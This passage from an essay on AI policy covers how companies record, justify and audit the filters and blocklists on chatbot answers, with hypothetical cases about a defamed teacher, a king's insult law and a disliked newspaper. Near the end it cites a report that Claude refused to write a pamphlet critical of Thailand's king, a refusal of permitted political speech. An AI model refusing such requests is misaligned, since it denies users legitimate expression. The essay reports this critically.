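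In the closing pages of the Oversight Board's report, the notice proposal mentions only legal restrictions, but the executive summary adds company policy, formal government requests and informal government pressure. Only the broader version could have covered the names in ChatGPT's filter. Neither version works well for a learned refusal, because the company may not know why the model refused. Suzor, a Board member, explains the Board's thinking in *An Export We Don't Want*. He suspects that poor checking, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the results, and he wants independent experts to keep assessing the models.

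Zittrain is more concerned with what companies decide for themselves. He wants them to disclose their system prompts and the many individual changes they make to a model's behaviour, because these can be "social and moral judgments". He also asks for an independent record of those choices, a more public process for making them, and rules that the companies don't write alone. His template for the record is the Lumen database, though he acknowledges it doesn't yet cover privacy requests to Google because of the complications. He thinks these measures would be needed most if two or three models came to dominate. With many models in use, a bad answer would be harder to correct everywhere but would carry less authority.

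The commitments of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) are the most detailed of the three but cover only government demands. A member company should ask for each demand in writing, with its legal basis and the responsible official's name, title and signature. It should interpret the demand narrowly, challenge it in court in appropriate cases, and tell users why it blocked something and on whose authority. Independent assessors review each member every two years. The GNI's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* applies these commitments to AI services, and Google and Meta belong to the working group behind it.

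These commitments have two large gaps. They would not have applied to Zittrain's entry, since no government asked for it. And when an official reports content under a company's own rules, the company often doesn't count the report as a government demand. Ross adds that current transparency reports don't seem to cover attempts to change a model's training data or guardrails.

### A test for each entry

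A checker also needs a standard for deciding whether an entry is justified. International human rights law has one, which the UN Human Rights Committee explains in its General Comment No. 34. A government that restricts speech must satisfy four conditions:

- **Legality:** a precise, public law allows the restriction and doesn't give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.
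- **Necessity:** the government can show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and a specific threat.
- **Proportionality:** no less intrusive measure would provide the protection.

The test binds governments, not companies. But UN principles on business say companies should respect human rights too, and the GNI brief tells them to apply the four conditions when a government intervenes in their AI services. A company could use the same test for its own entries, with a published policy in place of a law.

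The test gives a mixed result for the block on Zittrain's name. Preventing false statements about him was a legitimate aim, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have had a public rule for adding professors after a spot-check. Proportionality is harder to judge. Zittrain says that only a crude filter can reliably remove a particular word, and OpenAI may have had nothing better in early 2023. It has since described narrower tools, so blocking a whole name is now much harder to defend.

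The test still leaves room for disagreement because "public order" is vague enough for a government to cite against almost any protest, so it matters who applies the test.

### Arguments against outside checks

Companies can argue that choosing what an assistant says is a form of editing. Newspapers don't publish a list of the stories they decided not to print, and few people would want a government to demand one. This is a strong argument against letting a regulator order a company to discuss a topic, but a much weaker one against requiring a short notice when a filter stops an answer, because the company could still keep the filter. American courts haven't settled how far a law could go, but nothing prevents a company from agreeing to outside checks.

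Notices can also reveal what an entry was meant to hide. The evidence for this is good, since researchers identified dozens of people from links that Google had delisted. Companies can reduce the risk by using a general notice like Google's for answers about private people and reserving specific notices for governments, topics and news sources.

The hardest worry to answer is that a government overseer will become the censor. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Oversight Board's data with the FTC's proposal to police ideological distortion, in which all but one of the examples are hypothetical. A regulator that acts on imagined cases has a lot of freedom to choose its targets. A legislature could limit the regulator to factual matters, such as whether a company's records match its software, and leave the merits of each entry to someone else. But officials who can read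 a list can still pressure the company to add to it, so the company should log every suggestion from its regulator and show the log to researchers or a board.

Another objection is cost. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government* (2026), Zittrain predicts that AI companies will say they can't afford to run their models if they are liable for everything the models produce. Liability may be that expensive, but recording who asked for an entry costs very little. Reviewing entries individually is cheap for a "tiny number" of names and would become a serious expense only if requests approached the 177,000 Google received in Europe in 2024.

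### A teacher falsely accused of theft

Suppose an assistant tells people that a teacher stole money from her school. She sends the company the question, the answer and proof that she is the person described. A reviewer asks the question 100 times and gets the accusation in 30 of the answers. The reviewer finds no report of any theft, and the school confirms that no theft took place.

The company has a published rule on false accusations, and protecting the teacher's reputation is a legitimate aim. Blocking her name would remove her from answers about her school and affect everyone else with that name, so the reviewer first makes the assistant search the web when people ask about her. The accusation still appears in 2 answers out of 100. If 500 people a year ask about her, about ten would read it, so the reviewer adds a filter for that accusation about her.

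The company tells her what it has done, while users see only the general notice. When the company releases a new model, it privately asks it the same question 300 times with the filter off. If the accusation never appears, the model probably makes it less than 1% of the time, and the company can consider removing the entry.

If the company had refused her request, she could have appealed to an independent board, to a privacy regulator in Europe or to a court. A wrongly granted request is harder to catch, as with delisting. If she had been convicted and fooled the reviewer, no parent would know. A researcher should therefore check a sample of the requests the company granted.

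### A king protected by an insult law

A ministry phones the company and asks it to stop its assistant from criticising the king. The company logs the call and asks for a written demand. The ministry then sends a letter, signed by an official, in which it cites a law against insulting the monarch and demands a worldwide block.

The law is public, so the demand might meet the first condition, unless the law is too vague. The demand fails the other conditions. The UN committee says that heads of state are "legitimately subject to criticism and political opposition", and it has expressed concern about laws of this kind. The company should refuse the demand or challenge it in the country's courts.

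Refusing could be dangerous if the company has employees there, and the Global Network Initiative recognises that a company has to consider its staff's safety and liberty. If the company gives in, it can limit the block to users in that country and to the insults the law covers. The Oversight Board describes this kind of geographic blocking as a less restrictive way for social networks to comply. People elsewhere could still get a satirical poem about the king. People inside the country, who have the most reason to criticise him, could not, though they could still read about his reign.

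Users in the country should get a notice naming the law and the ministry. If a court forbids the notice, the confidential record may be the only evidence of the demand, and an outside assessor should read it. Local judges may be unwilling to rule against the king, so the company itself should reconsider the entry every six months and remove it if the law changes or the order expires.

The company also has to test the assistant from abroad. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude declined to make a pamphlet critical of Thailand's king but would make one about King Charles. If the assistant refuses in countries where the company has ordered no block, there may be no list entry to remove, and the company will have to look for the cause in the model's training.

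### A newspaper the owner dislikes

Suppose a newspaper publishes a critical investigation of a businessman who also owns an AI company, and he tells the head of search to stop the company's assistant from using the newspaper. The log should name him as the requester. If the entry lists only "quality team", anyone who checks it later will start with the wrong idea of who made the request.

The company's published rule allows it to exclude unreliable sources. The reviewer checks 200 articles from the newspaper and 200 from each of three rivals, and finds errors in 2% of the newspaper's articles and in 1% to 3% of each rival's. Reliability therefore gives no reason to single out this newspaper. Human rights law also weighs against excluding it. The UN committee says that penalising a news outlet solely for criticising the government can never be a necessary restriction, and an owner's grudge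 is no better a reason for penalising one.

The reviewer rejects the request, but the owner can overrule the reviewer. This would probably be lawful in the United States, since the owner isn't the government and may have a right to choose his product's sources. The company should then publish the exclusion and tell the newspaper. The newspaper's editor could respond in print, and users who wanted its reporting could choose another assistant.

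The owner may prefer to keep the exclusion secret, and users are unlikely to notice it. It is most likely to become known if an employee reports the change or a researcher compares the search logs with the published list. If the company has advertised its assistant as neutral, a regulator could use that evidence to challenge the advertising without judging the newspaper.
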